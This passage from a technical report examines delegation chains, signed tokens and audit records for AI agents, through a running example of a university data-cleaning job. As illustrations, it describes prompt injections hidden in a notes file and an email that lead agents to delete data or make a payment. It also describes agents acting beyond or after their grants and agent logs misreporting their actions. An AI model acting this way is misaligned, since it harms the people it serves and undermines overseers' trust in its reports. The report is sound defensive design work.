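2. Verify the signature on each later grant, and check that whoever made it was the recipient of the grant before.
3. Compare each scope and expiry time with those of the previous grant.
4. Have Analyst sign something with its private key, as in DPoP.
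5. Check that no one has revoked any of the grants.
6. Check that the requested action is within the last scope, and that Maria herself may use the file in question.

The second half of step 6 guards against the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Suppose Analyst may read any river's gauge files, but Maria may read only one river's. Somebody could trick Analyst into reading another river's files, and a check of the agent's scope alone would allow it. Reece therefore requires that both the agent's authority and the person's entitlements permit the action.

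If a check fails or cannot be completed, the service should refuse the request. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, applies this rule even during network outages.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes splitting the information in a delegation among three tokens. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "log in with" buttons, in which an OpenID provider confirms a user's identity to other services.

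- The user's ID token describes Maria. The provider signs it, just as it does for an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token describes Planner, with an identifier and optional attributes much like those in Chan and colleagues' scheme.
- The delegation token authorizes Planner to act for Maria. Maria signs it. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with the scope and the conditions under which it is valid. It can also give an address where services report what the agent did.

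A service verifies Maria's signature, checks that the two references match valid tokens, and reads the scope. Because the delegation is separate, Maria can end Planner's job without giving up her own login, and can give Planner a second job without describing Planner again. Her signature is also better evidence than a server's record that she was logged in. But she needs a signing key, which a password login doesn't give her.

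Few people would write the scope by hand, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that Maria describe it in ordinary language. A language model translates her description into exact rules about files and services, and she reviews the rules before they take effect. The paper rejects ordinary language as the only control because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them.

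The three tokens cover one hop, from a person to an agent. Analyst would need a further grant from Planner, or a separate one from Maria.

### Human Delegation Provenance

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) keeps the whole chain in one token, which Dalugoda (2026) designed to travel with a task from agent to agent. The token has six top-level fields. The values for Maria's job are invented.

| Field | What it holds | For Maria's job |
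|---|---|---|
| `hdp` | version of the protocol | 0.1 |
| `header` | token number, times of issue and expiry (24 hours apart by default), session number, and optionally the number of a token that this one replaces | issued 15 March, 13:00; session R-88 |
| `principal` | an identifier for the person and its type, such as an email address or a code that only the application can interpret; optionally a display name and a credential showing that she is human | staff-2291, type `opaque` |
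| `scope` | the person's intent in ordinary language, the sensitivity of the data, and whether network access and persistence are allowed; optionally lists of tools and resources and a maximum number of hops | "clean the river-gauge readings"; internal; no network access; persistence allowed; at most 2 hops |
| `chain` | for each hop, a sequence number, the agent's identifier and type, the time, a summary of the action, the number of the parent hop and a signature; optionally a fingerprint of the agent | 1: planner-19c2; 2: analyst-7f3a |
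| `signature` | key identifier, algorithm and root signature | the issuer's |

The issuer computes the root signature over the header, principal and scope while the chain is still empty. Each hop's signature then covers the root signature, all earlier hops and the hop itself. If somebody changes Planner's entry after Analyst has joined, the signatures on both hops fail verification.

A verifier checks, in order, the protocol version, the expiry time, the root signature, the sequence of hops for gaps, the hop signatures, the number of hops and the session number. The verifier needs no network connection. According to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

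According to the paper's abstract, anyone can verify the full record with only the issuer's public key and the session number. This is true in version 0.1 because the issuer's key signs every hop. But Planner and Analyst don't sign anything with their own keys, so a valid hop doesn't prove that the named agent took part. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop signature shows only that the issuer recorded the hop. Version 0.2 is supposed to bind hops to separate agents' keys.

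The single key also creates a practical problem because, in the paper's design, each agent extends the chain before passing it on. The agents must either hold the issuer's private key, which means Analyst could write an entry in Planner's name, or send each new hop to the issuer for signing. Sending hops to the issuer requires a connection, even though checking them doesn't.

The hops have no scope field either. Planner can't record that it gave Analyst less authority than it had received, except perhaps in the free-text summary, so a verifier can't check whether the authority was narrowed. Dalugoda leaves enforcement of the token's overall scope to the application, not HDP.

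Deleting the last hop also goes unnoticed. Dalugoda argues that removing a hop breaks the signatures on that hop and all later ones, but no hop follows the last one. If Analyst removed its own hop from the token and passed on the rest, the root signature, Planner's hop and the sequence numbers would all still be correct. A service could catch this only by comparing the last name in the chain with the agent making the request, and the seven checks don't include that comparison.

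### Whose signature should be on a hop?

Token exchange and HDP 0.1 both rely on an issuer that vouches for the chain. In the alternative design, the parties to each hop sign it. Planner would sign a grant that contains Analyst's public key, a scope, an expiry time and the hash of Maria's grant. Analyst would sign an acceptance, as in step (2) of the derivation.

| | An issuer vouches for the chain | Every hop signs |
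|---|---|---|
| What Analyst's entry proves | the issuer recorded Analyst | a holder of Analyst's private key accepted the grant |
| Keys the verifier needs to trust | the issuer's | one for each party, or a certificate for each |
| Who can invent a hop | the issuer, or a thief with its key | somebody who controls the keys on both sides |
| Who has to take part in adding a hop | the issuer | the two parties |
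| Effect of a stolen key | false chains for everyone | false hops for one party |

The difference matters if the cleaned table is wrong and Analyst's operator denies that Analyst worked on it. Under the issuer's design, the university can produce only an entry that its own server signed. If Analyst signed an acceptance, the operator has to argue that somebody stole or misused the key.

Signatures at every hop can't always prevent an agent from inventing a sub-agent. Planner could generate a second key pair for a made-up sub-agent and sign both halves of the grant. Workload identity makes this harder because Planner would need a second registered process to hold the second key, but that process could still be idle while Planner does the work.

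Inside one university, an issuer that vouches for the chain is probably enough, since everyone already relies on the same login server. When the parties have different interests, the evidence should come from the agents' own keys. Neither design is common yet. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of thirty deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Two draft proposals for OAuth address the intermediate steps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the path. They propose six profiles, including ones that disclose the full path, a subset of it or only the actor. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a uniform `act` claim for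 several kinds of token and a way to classify the actors. Its March 2026 editor's copy also specifies how to tie keys to the current presenter and to earlier actors.

### Ending a delegation early

Suppose Maria changes her mind at 13:40, while Analyst is paused, and the university cancels Planner's token. Analyst's token doesn't expire until 15:00. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another is a one-time event that creates no lasting link between them. A server may cancel the new token when the old one is cancelled, but the standard doesn't require it. Analyst could resume at 13:50 and produce the dam hypothesis under authority that Maria believed she had withdrawn.

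Lampson and colleagues dealt with this by making delegations short-lived. A delegation lasts perhaps 30 minutes, and the delegate has to request a renewal before it runs out. A proof of authority is valid only as long as its shortest-lived part, so everything further down the chain lapses too. If Maria stopped renewing at 13:40, Planner's authority would end by 14:10, and so would Analyst's. This works poorly when the person has gone home and the job runs overnight. Lampson and colleagues suggested a permanently available program that would renew on the user's behalf, but had not worked out the details.

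HDP has no list of revoked tokens. It relies on an expiry time and a session number, which makes a token useless outside the session it was issued for. The default lifetime of 24 hours is long for an agent that can do serious damage in a minute, and Dalugoda recommends minutes where security requirements are high. A rival proposal, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to check a central registry before every action. This stops a revoked agent almost at once if the registry is reachable.

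Reece's requirements fall in between. They have a service keep a local copy of the revocation list and refuse requests when that copy is older than a set limit. If the limit is ten minutes, a revoked grant can keep working for about ten minutes after it appears on the list. No method removes the delay entirely. Bucci and Lu point out that a revocation can arrive while an action is under way, and they want organizations to decide beforehand whether such actions may finish and how to record them.

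### Between organizations

The problem becomes harder when Analyst asks a national water agency for calibration data, because the agency doesn't use the university's login server and may never have dealt with the university.

Reece separates the agency's task of obtaining the university's public key, which shared infrastructure can make easy, from its task of establishing that the key belongs to the university. No protocol can do the second task by itself, because somebody has to first connect a key to a real institution. After that, the university can sign each new key with the old one, so the agency doesn't have to repeat that step.

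The agency could ask the university about every request. Reece argues against depending on this, because it slows the request, fails whenever the university's server is down and shows the university each time its agents use the service. The agency avoids these problems if it can check the chain by itself, but its revocation data will be slightly out of date.

The chain also has to identify Maria in a way that Planner and Analyst can't alter, but it doesn't have to include her name. Jones allows for a pseudonymous user in the token, and HDP accepts a code that means nothing to outsiders. The agency could then verify that the university vouches for staff-2291, and ask the university who that is if something goes wrong. W3C's Verifiable Credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can show to any service, are another way to reveal only what is needed. *Authenticated Delegation and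 Authorized AI Agents* considers them as an alternative to OpenID tokens but notes that developers would have to rebuild functions such as revocation.

A scope that is valid at the university may mean something else at the agency. For example, `gauges.read` might cover published readings at the university and raw sensor data at the agency. Bucci and Lu warn that such differences can lead a service to permit actions the person never intended, even if every signature is valid.

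Some limits are especially difficult to pass along. For example, Maria might require a person to approve any deletion at the moment it happens. Reece wants this requirement to be part of the delegated authority, so that agents further down the chain can tighten it but never remove it. The draft includes reports from the developers of two systems, EMILIA and OASNT, that meet other parts of the approval requirement but don't pass it down the chain. EMILIA's current mapping to the token formats has no place for it, and OASNT keeps it in the receiving service's own settings.

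Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets one organization independently verify a chain of delegated authority from another organization, where the authority has been narrowed but is still bound to the same person, and also supports revocation and audit.

### Hops that use a plain API key

Many services don't accept any of these tokens. If the water agency uses an API key, its log contains only the key, just as it would contain only the login if forty agents shared one. Surapani and colleagues write that a fixed key can't be tied to the task's purpose, the person behind it, a period of validity or a chain of sub-agents.

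Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, raised the problem on an IETF mailing list in 2026. He described an agent that shops for a consumer on many retail sites, some of which recognize users only by a session cookie. He asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one or more hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. He also asked for a form of evidence that is tied to the content of the action and would work whether or not the site supports OAuth.

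The university could improve tracing on its own side by keeping the API key on a gateway, a server that all requests to the agency have to pass through. Analyst presents its chain to the gateway, which checks it, records the request and then calls the agency with the key. The agents never see the key, so they can't use it to bypass the gateway. The chain still ends at the gateway, so an investigator has to match the university's record with the agency's by time and content, unless the agency agrees to store a request number as well.

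An agent can also have a valid delegation chain and act without using it. Suppose Planner holds a properly signed delegation but also runs in a browser where Maria is logged in. It can show the delegation to anyone who asks, yet delete a file through her browser session. Reece calls such leftover access ambient authority. The operator can prevent the problem by running Planner without Maria's cookies or passwords. If a verifier can't rule out another route to the file, Reece recommends that it report that the delegation is valid but that it can't determine whether the delegation governed the act.

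## Who should keep the records, and who may read them?

A signed delegation shows what Planner was allowed to do. To find out whether Planner deleted a file under that delegation or through Maria's open browser session, an investigator also needs a record of the deletion. Somebody must have written that record, kept it unchanged and agreed to hand it over. If the university that runs Planner did all of this alone, the investigator has to trust the university's account.

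*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to divide the work. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted it as individuals, so it is not a standard and the IETF has not endorsed it. The version of 7 September 2026 expires in March 2027. The draft describes an overall design and lists the formats that somebody would still have to specify.

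One of its examples is a traveller who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company may have an accurate log, but nothing connects the entries to each other or to her request.

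### Four types of record

An audit record describes one event in an agent's work and links it to the events before it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types. Interaction records hold what people and agents tell each other, including requests, replies, approvals and refusals. Authorization transition records hold changes in what an agent may do, from the first grant to its expiry or withdrawal. Delegation records hold one party's grant of authority to another, and action records hold what an agent did to an outside system. For Maria's task, one of each might look like this.

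```
interaction
  event_id          int-1
  trace_id          trace-r88
  timestamp         15 March 2026, 13:00
  actor             maria@example.edu
  content           "Clean the river-gauge readings."

authorization transition
  event_id          auth-1
  trace_id          trace-r88
  parent_id         int-1
  timestamp         13:01
  previous_state    no access
  new_state         gauges.read, clean.write, agents.start
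  trigger           approval by maria@example.edu

delegation
  event_id          del-1
  trace_id          trace-r88
  parent_id         int-1
  timestamp         13:02
  delegator         planner-19c2
  delegatee         analyst-7f3a
  scope             gauges.read, clean.write
  expires_at        15:00

action
  event_id          act-1
  trace_id          trace-r88
  parent_id         int-1
  timestamp         13:31
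  actor             analyst-7f3a
  on_behalf_of      maria@example.edu
  operation         save cleaned table, hash 9e07...
  delegation_chain  maria@example.edu, planner-19c2, analyst-7f3a
```

Most of the field names come from the draft, which calls them placeholders. Kühlewind and Birkholz give no example of an interaction record and suggest taking its format from a separate draft on recording agent conversations.

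All records of the job share one trace identifier, here `trace-r88`, and a record's `parent_id` refers to an earlier event that led to the recorded one. Whenever Planner or Analyst sends a request, it includes the trace identifier in a header or in an extra part of its access token, and the receiving system copies the identifier into its own records. An auditor can later collect records from several organizations, select those with `trace-r88` and follow the `parent_id` values back to Maria's request, so no central program has to watch the whole job.

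The interaction record contains the request missing from the PROV graph, so a reader can see from `int-1` that Maria didn't ask for a hypothesis about a dam.

If Maria withdrew her permission at 13:40, the withdrawal would be recorded as another authorization transition, with an empty `new_state`. An auditor could then replay the transitions in order and establish that Analyst saved the table while it had permission but produced the hypothesis after the withdrawal. However, if two organizations' clocks differ by a few seconds, a withdrawal and a request made close together may appear in the wrong order. The record also gives the time of Maria's decision, but some services may have learned of it later.

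The `delegation_chain` field is just a list of names. The signed evidence for it stays in the token's nested `act` claims, so an auditor who doubts that Planner brought in Analyst also needs the token. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method of reconciling the field with the token for later work. They also restrict the design to investigations after the event. Using the same records to stop an agent mid-job may be possible, but they treat it as out of scope.

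### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

Letting Analyst write its own action records would be the easiest arrangement, but the log could then repeat the very mistakes that people usually consult it to check for. If Analyst misread a column of feet as metres, its log will list the readings as metres too. A language model can also produce a plausible description of its work that doesn't match the calls it made. And an attacker who has taken control of Analyst with a hidden instruction in a file can use the same instruction to control what Analyst logs.

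A signature doesn't solve this, because whoever controls Analyst's key can write a different entry next month and sign that. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records are useful to the engineers who monitor it, but argue that those records alone can't give a third party evidence the agent's side can't later deny.

### A separate recorder

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service that is separate from the agent. The service observes prompts, tool calls, the launch of sub-agents and the end of each run, puts these events into a standard form and signs them with its own key. Its record doesn't depend on Analyst's account, so if Analyst reports that it read two files and the service observed fourteen requests, the investigator can rely on the service's record.

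A recorder captures only what passes through it. If Analyst has a second route to the internet, its requests on that route aren't recorded, so the operator has to block all other routes. If information about a dam comes from the model's training data, there is no request to record.

It also matters who runs the recorder. The draft lets the process that hosts an agent serve as its recorder, which is simpler but makes it easier for the agent and the recorder to collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz would then rely on a transparency log, described below, to make the records hard to deny. The draft also lets each agent keep its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already share. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this requires more trust in the operators. It is still useful between parties with opposing interests, because if an airline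 alters its records, they will no longer match the booking agency's copy. It would add almost nothing between Planner and Analyst, since the university runs both.

At least one company, Traefik Labs, has announced a product of this kind. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that records each agent request it allowed or refused, along with the policy applied, the person and the agent. The refusals matter to an auditor checking whether the controls worked. Traefik Labs keeps this record separate from ordinary monitoring data and says it contains every decision, not just a sample. The gateway can't record what a request led to, so a full investigation also needs the application's own records. All of this is the vendor's description of a product it planned to release by the end of September 2026.

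### Records kept by the service

Suppose again that Analyst asks the national water agency for calibration data. The agency can make its own record of the request, tied to the credential that Analyst presented. Kühlewind and Birkholz want such records to show the request the service received, whatever the agent reported. Someone at the university who edits the university's records can't change the agency's. If the two records disagree, at least one is wrong, and the investigator knows which request to examine.

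The draft is unclear about how these records fit its four types. In its overview, agents write action records and outside services write "service records". But its list of types has no service record, and it defines an action record as one captured where the action took effect, which sounds like the service's copy. A finished standard would have to settle this, because an action record from Analyst and one from the water agency are very different evidence, even if every field is the same.

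A service can also record only part of what happened. The agency can record that Analyst asked for the calibration of gauge 12, but not what Analyst concluded from it. If the agency sent the wrong calibration file, it may want to hide the mistake, so its record of what it sent deserves as much suspicion as Analyst's. If the service belongs to the same organization as the agent, as the university's own gauge server does, its record provides no outside check.

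### Transparency logs and receipts

A transparency log is an append-only register that makes later deletions or changes detectable. The recorder submits each signed record, or just its hash, and gets back a receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on SCITT, a separate IETF design for such logs, in which the receipt ties the record to a position in the log.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. If Maria's four records were the only entries, the tree would look like this, where `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256.

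```
h1 = H(int-1)     h2 = H(auth-1)     h3 = H(del-1)     h4 = H(act-1)

h12  = H(h1, h2)
h34  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The log's operator signs the root. The receipt for `act-1` consists of its position, the hashes `h3` and `h12`, and the signed root. Anyone who has `act-1` can compute `h4`, combine it with `h3` to get `h34`, combine `h12` with `h34`, and compare the result with the root. If a single digit of `act-1` has changed, the comparison fails. Even in a log with a million entries, a receipt contains only about twenty hashes.

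Suppose the table turns out to be faulty and somebody at the university deletes `act-1` from its store. The log still has `h4` as its fourth entry, so an auditor who compares the store with the log finds an entry without a record. The university can't replace the deleted record with a more flattering version, because the new version would have a different hash.

If the log's operator helps by also removing the entry from the log, the root changes. Anyone who kept the receipt has the operator's signature on a root that included `act-1`, and can demand proof that the current log only adds entries to the old one. This proof takes a few hashes, but an operator who removed an entry can't produce it.

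This works only if somebody outside the university has kept the receipt or an old root. It also fails if the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each reader only one. Kühlewind and Birkholz write in one place that no auditor with access to the log can be given an inconsistent view. But in their security section they don't assume that a single log is enough, and they advise anyone worried about a compromised log to register records in several logs and check that the logs agree. They are right to be cautious there, because a signature on a root doesn't show that everybody received the same root.

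Traefik Labs uses separately administered witnesses, which let an outsider check that nobody has rewritten or shortened the log's history. Emile Vauge, the company's founder, says this works even when the operator controls both the log and its signing key. The protection covers only history that a witness has already seen, so the operator can still change anything it hasn't yet shown to one.

A receipt proves only that an entry existed when the log registered it, not that the entry is true. If the recorder writes in `act-1` that Analyst converted every reading to metres when it converted only half of them, the log issues the same receipt as for an accurate entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow registration to wait until there is a network connection, and until then the recorder can still rewrite the entry.

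A receipt also can't show that no records are missing, because the log contains only what somebody submitted. Links between records sometimes reveal a gap. If `del-1` were missing, an auditor could notice that `act-1` lists Analyst after Planner with no matching delegation record. But none of the other three records refers to `act-1`, so if it were missing, they would look complete. Kühlewind and Birkholz call for registering "consequential" records but give no test for identifying them. Analyst's remark about a dam would probably not have seemed consequential at the time.

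The table compares the three remedies in cases where Analyst's own log is wrong or incomplete.

| What goes wrong | Separate recorder | Water agency's record | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst logs a request to the agency that it never sent | exposes it | exposes it | no help |
| The university edits its record of a request a month later | exposes it if an outsider runs the recorder | exposes it | exposes it |
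| Analyst looks up a map on another website and doesn't log it | exposes it if the lookup passed through the recorder | no help | no help |
| The university and the agency agree on a false record from the start | exposes it if an outsider runs the recorder | no help | no help |

### What the draft doesn't solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their design leaves open, one of which is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened on its side. If the water agency keeps no records, an investigator has only the university's. The university could at least note that it asked for a record and got none. The draft similarly treats the absence of attestation, the signed evidence of what software was running, as worth recording.

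The operators of all the roles could also collude. If the university, the recorder, the agency and the log agree on a false history, every signature and receipt will still be valid. Four separate organizations may find this hard to arrange and keep secret. But one cloud company could easily run the agent, the recorder, the store and the log, and could then falsify everything by itself. An auditor should therefore count the organizations involved rather than the components.

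They also leave out alignment, meaning whether the model behind the agent pursues what people want from it. Records can help someone discover afterwards that it didn't.

For work inside one university, a separate recorder and an outside witness to the log are probably enough. If the parties may later dispute who was at fault, as with the traveller's ticket, each side should keep its own record, and neither should run the log.

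### What a chain reveals about a person

The better these records work, the more their readers can learn about the person the agent acts for. A record of cleaning river data reveals little about Maria, but Flanagan lists tasks that would reveal much more, such as getting help with websites because of a disability, managing a medical condition, working out whether you can afford to retire, or looking for a new contract without current clients finding out.

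Flanagan argues that agents could expose more about people than companies already learn from tracking their web browsing. A browsing history might show that somebody visited several airline websites, but her instruction to an agent might include her medical condition, her budget and her wish to attend a job interview without her employer's knowledge. In the draft's design, this instruction would be an interaction record, and its trace identifier would also appear in the records of every service that the agent contacted.

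Flanagan points out that nobody in the transaction necessarily needs all of this information. A service can establish that an agent is authorized to do something without knowing who authorized it. A website that quotes fares, for example, may need to check that the agent is allowed to ask, but it doesn't need the traveller's name or the reason for her trip. Flanagan adds that identifying a program as an agent needn't identify its user, but that the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent might. For instance, if the traveller signs every delegation with the same key, any two websites that compare keys will discover that they have the same customer, even if neither knows her name.

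The argument is convincing for the services that an agent deals with, but an auditor in a refund dispute eventually has to connect the ticket with the person who asked for it. Giving the service proof of authority while another party keeps the link to the person can meet both needs. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe several ways to separate the proof from the link.

They want the standard to allow hashed payloads. The recorder logs only a hash of the conversation and keeps the text somewhere with restricted access. People who read the log can't read the conversation, and the traveller can later have the text deleted, which an append-only log wouldn't allow. But the auditor then depends on whoever keeps the text. Once the text is gone, the hash can be used to verify a surviving copy but not to recover the content. Hashing alone also protects short messages badly, because a reader can hash "approved"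 and "refused" and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing prevents this, if the recorder keeps the number secret. Anyone who reads the log can still see that an interaction took place, and when.

Per-service pseudonyms give each service a different identifier for the job, instead of using one for the whole chain. The airline might record the job as `a81` and the hotel as `f02`, so they can't match their records by identifier. An auditor can't either without the table that links the pseudonyms, and if its keeper loses the table, the auditor can't trace the job across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using these pseudonyms where nobody needs to correlate the records. The protection is limited, because the airline and the hotel may both have the traveller's name, email address or payment card.

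Encrypting the chain identifier keeps the records linked but lets only chosen auditors follow the link. The airline stores a string it can't decipher, and an auditor decrypts it to find the other records of the same job. The string has to be different each time, or it would serve as an identifier itself. This preserves more of the trail than pseudonyms do, but somebody has to choose the auditors before a dispute arises, and any other investigator needs their help. The airline's engineers can't use the trail to find a fault, and anyone who steals an auditor's key can read every identifier encrypted for that auditor.

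For requests that leave an organization, the draft proposes an opaque reference. When Analyst contacts the water agency, the university replaces the list of Maria, Planner and Analyst with a meaningless string such as `u-5f20`, and keeps its own record of what the string stands for. As with the code staff-2291, the agency has to ask the university if something goes wrong, and the university may be the party under suspicion. The university could reduce this problem by registering a hash of the record in an outside log before sending the request. That would prevent it from changing its answer later, though it could still refuse to answer.

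Even with an opaque reference, outsiders can estimate how large the job was and how the agents divided it up if the trace and parent identifiers cross the border unchanged. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that people already use data from similar tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets for attack. And if an organization uses opaque references only for sensitive jobs, the reference marks the job as sensitive. It is safer to use them by default and reveal more where there is a reason, as Maria might do so that other laboratories can find the run behind her table.

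### Who may read them

The draft provides for "an authorized auditor" but does not specify who authorizes the auditor. It also proposes an optional tool for searching records by session, principal, agent, tool or time range, with access and privacy controls. Without strict controls, a search by principal could return records of everything any agent had done for Maria.

A reasonable division would let each service read its own records and let users read everything about their own tasks, as far as this doesn't expose other people. An outside auditor would get the information connecting the records only for a particular dispute. The employer's access is harder to decide. Maria's university runs her agents and has good reason to keep their records, but an employee who uses an agent at work to look for another job would be leaving the evidence with her employer, who she least wants to see it.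 Storing records of private and professional tasks separately would help her more than encrypting them with a key her employer holds.

A standard is unlikely to settle these questions. The email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Brooks, 2026) contains a draft charter for an IETF working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). The group would define data formats and protocol extensions but leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

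Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated the charter in May 2026. One participant, Thomas Fossati, saw considerable overlap with existing groups, including WIMSE and OAuth, which he called both good and bad. He and Dick Brooks also asked how the group would handle identity. Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on other groups' identity mechanisms and create no new ones, and she added a sentence to the charter saying so.

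New IETF groups often begin with a "Birds of a Feather" session, an open meeting to find out whether there is a well-defined problem and enough people to work on it. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested such a session, listing Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as proponents and an expected attendance of about a hundred. The request history shows that Kühlewind filed it on 22 May and that its status changed to "Declined" on 6 July, but it doesn't include a reason.

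The session took place four months later at IETF 127 in San Francisco, scheduled for 14 to 20 November. The agenda included a talk by Kühlewind on the architecture, three use cases (end users, cloud services in companies, and the auditing of audio and text), half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter, and ten minutes for closing questions. It excluded presentations of draft solutions. A brief search found no minutes, poll or decision from the session, so it is unclear whether the IETF will form the group.

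## Does a complete chain show that the person authorized the act?

Suppose that every record of Maria's job exists, every signature is valid and nobody has altered the log. An investigator can follow the chain from Analyst's last act back to Maria, and may conclude that she authorized it. That conclusion could mean any of four things:

1. Analyst held a permission that came from Maria.
2. The permission covered this act.
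3. Maria intended the act.
4. Maria would have approved the act if somebody had asked her.

The first two can be true when the last two are false. Either of the last two can also be true without the other. Maria had asked only for cleaning, so she didn't intend the dam hypothesis, but she might have been glad to approve it. She did intend Analyst to remove duplicates, but she would have refused if she had seen that the "duplicates" included 200 genuine readings from a flood.

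### What signatures can prove

Signatures are good evidence for the first claim, as long as the verifier also has a reliable clock and an up-to-date revocation list.

Signatures prove what the scope was, but to check the second claim, somebody also has to compare the act with that scope. This is easy if the scope is "write to the `clean` folder" and hard if it is "share results". The comparison also needs a trustworthy record of the act.

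Signatures can't prove the third or fourth claim. Non-repudiation is evidence that prevents somebody from credibly denying what they did. Surapani and colleagues distinguish non-repudiation of key use, which a signature provides, from non-repudiation of intent, which would require evidence that a person understood and wanted the specific effect. They consider the second an open problem. A model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the goal Maria approved and the act Analyst performed, and it leaves no cryptographic record. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography won't close this gap. Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that a cryptographically correct record is also correct in meaning.

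### Four variants of Maria's job

| Variant | Did the agent hold a permission? | Did it cover the act? | Did Maria intend the act? | Would she have approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst publishes the table under a permission to "share results" | yes | yes, on a broad reading | no, she meant two colleagues | no, she hadn't checked the table |
| Analyst carries on after Maria withdraws consent | its token still works, but her grant has ended | only under the old grant | not any more | no, she had said stop |
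| A sentence in a file makes Analyst delete high readings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Planner keeps running for months after the project ends | yes | yes | only during the project | unknown |

**Publishing under a broad permission.** Bucci and Lu write that people grant more access than a task needs because a precise scope is inconvenient to define, and because systems often request extra access as a precaution and have little incentive to limit themselves. Rules about delegation have traditionally assumed a human delegate who can notice an ambiguity and ask about it. Analyst might ask whom Maria wants to share with, but the permission doesn't require it to. The chain is still useful because it shows that Analyst stayed within the grant and that the problem was the grant's wording.

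Maria withdraws her permission at 13:40, and Analyst resumes at 13:50. The service accepts Analyst's request because its token still works, but Maria no longer consents. Her withdrawal appears in the authorization transition records.

Otsuka and colleagues note that services typically have no direct channel back to a token's issuer. They describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), which lets an issuer immediately notify subscribed services that it has withdrawn access. This would shorten the ten-minute gap in Maria's case, but the notice wouldn't include her reason. If she stopped the job because it cost too much, she may still be happy to keep what Analyst found.

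The gauge readings come with a notes file, in which somebody has instructed agents to delete every reading above three metres. Engineers call this kind of instruction a prompt injection. Analyst follows it and saves the shortened table in the `clean` folder, where it has permission to write. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout.

A chain does expose some cases of this kind. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts the valid credential and pays. An investigator with the full chain would notice that the user never granted a right to pay. Analyst's deletion wouldn't stand out, because removing readings is a normal part of cleaning.

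A record of what Analyst read before it saved the table would help more. Surapani and colleagues propose labelling each text in an agent's context by its source, and requiring fresh authorization before an agent that has read untrusted material writes anything. Applied strictly, this rule would interrupt nearly every data-cleaning job, since the files usually come from somewhere else.

**An agent that keeps running after its project ends.** In this variant, Maria lets Planner clean each night's new readings. The project ends in June, nobody turns Planner off, and in October it is still overwriting files that another team now uses. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. A token's lifetime is separate from the task's, so the token can still be valid after the task is over. Short-lived tokens don't help if a program renews them automatically.

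The old permission may even come to cover more actions. Surapani and colleagues observe that adding a tool to a deployment lets its agents do more without any change to their code. If Maria's grant covers "the tools of this deployment" and the university adds a publishing tool in August, Planner can publish under a permission she gave in March. A better grant would end when the project closes, after a fixed number of runs, or if Maria goes a month without confirming it. Surapani and colleagues also want operators to obtain new approval when they add a tool.

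### Recording the intent in words

Scopes contain little about purpose. Suppose Maria had written, "Clean the readings for my flood study. I'll check the table before anyone else sees it." A reader would know that Analyst shouldn't have published the table, that deleting the high readings defeats the purpose of the job, and that Planner had no reason to continue once the study was finished. The reader couldn't learn any of this from the scope `clean.write`.

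Bucci and Lu argue that credentials and tokens reduce a richer arrangement to something software can process, and that its conditions and purposes may be lost. An agent can then stay within its technical authorization and still depart from what the person meant. The loss is most likely when authority passes from one organization to another, because the receiving organization doesn't share the sender's unwritten expectations.

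The words should be Maria's own. Surapani and colleagues warn that intermediate agents may discard or summarize the original task, so Planner's paraphrase is weaker evidence. Each grant could include a hash of her sentence, with the text stored under restricted access. This would also help with a problem Otsuka and colleagues identify in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Its tool calls have no verifiable reference to the consent that justified them. The recorder should register the hash before the work starts, so that nobody can write a statement of intent afterwards to fit what the agent did.

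The main objection is that software can't check such a sentence mechanically. The gauge server can compare `clean.write` with a request to write a file, but it has no rule for deciding whether deleting a flood reading counts as cleaning. The university could ask a second language model to decide, but the notes file might mislead that model too, and the model might answer differently tomorrow. A vague sentence such as "Help with my river project" could also be stretched to cover almost anything.

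The objection is right about blocking requests. It is a weaker argument against keeping the sentence for investigators, who can consider what Maria meant by "clean" and ask her colleagues how they use the word. The sentence should therefore accompany the enforceable scope, not replace it.

### Turning intent into limits

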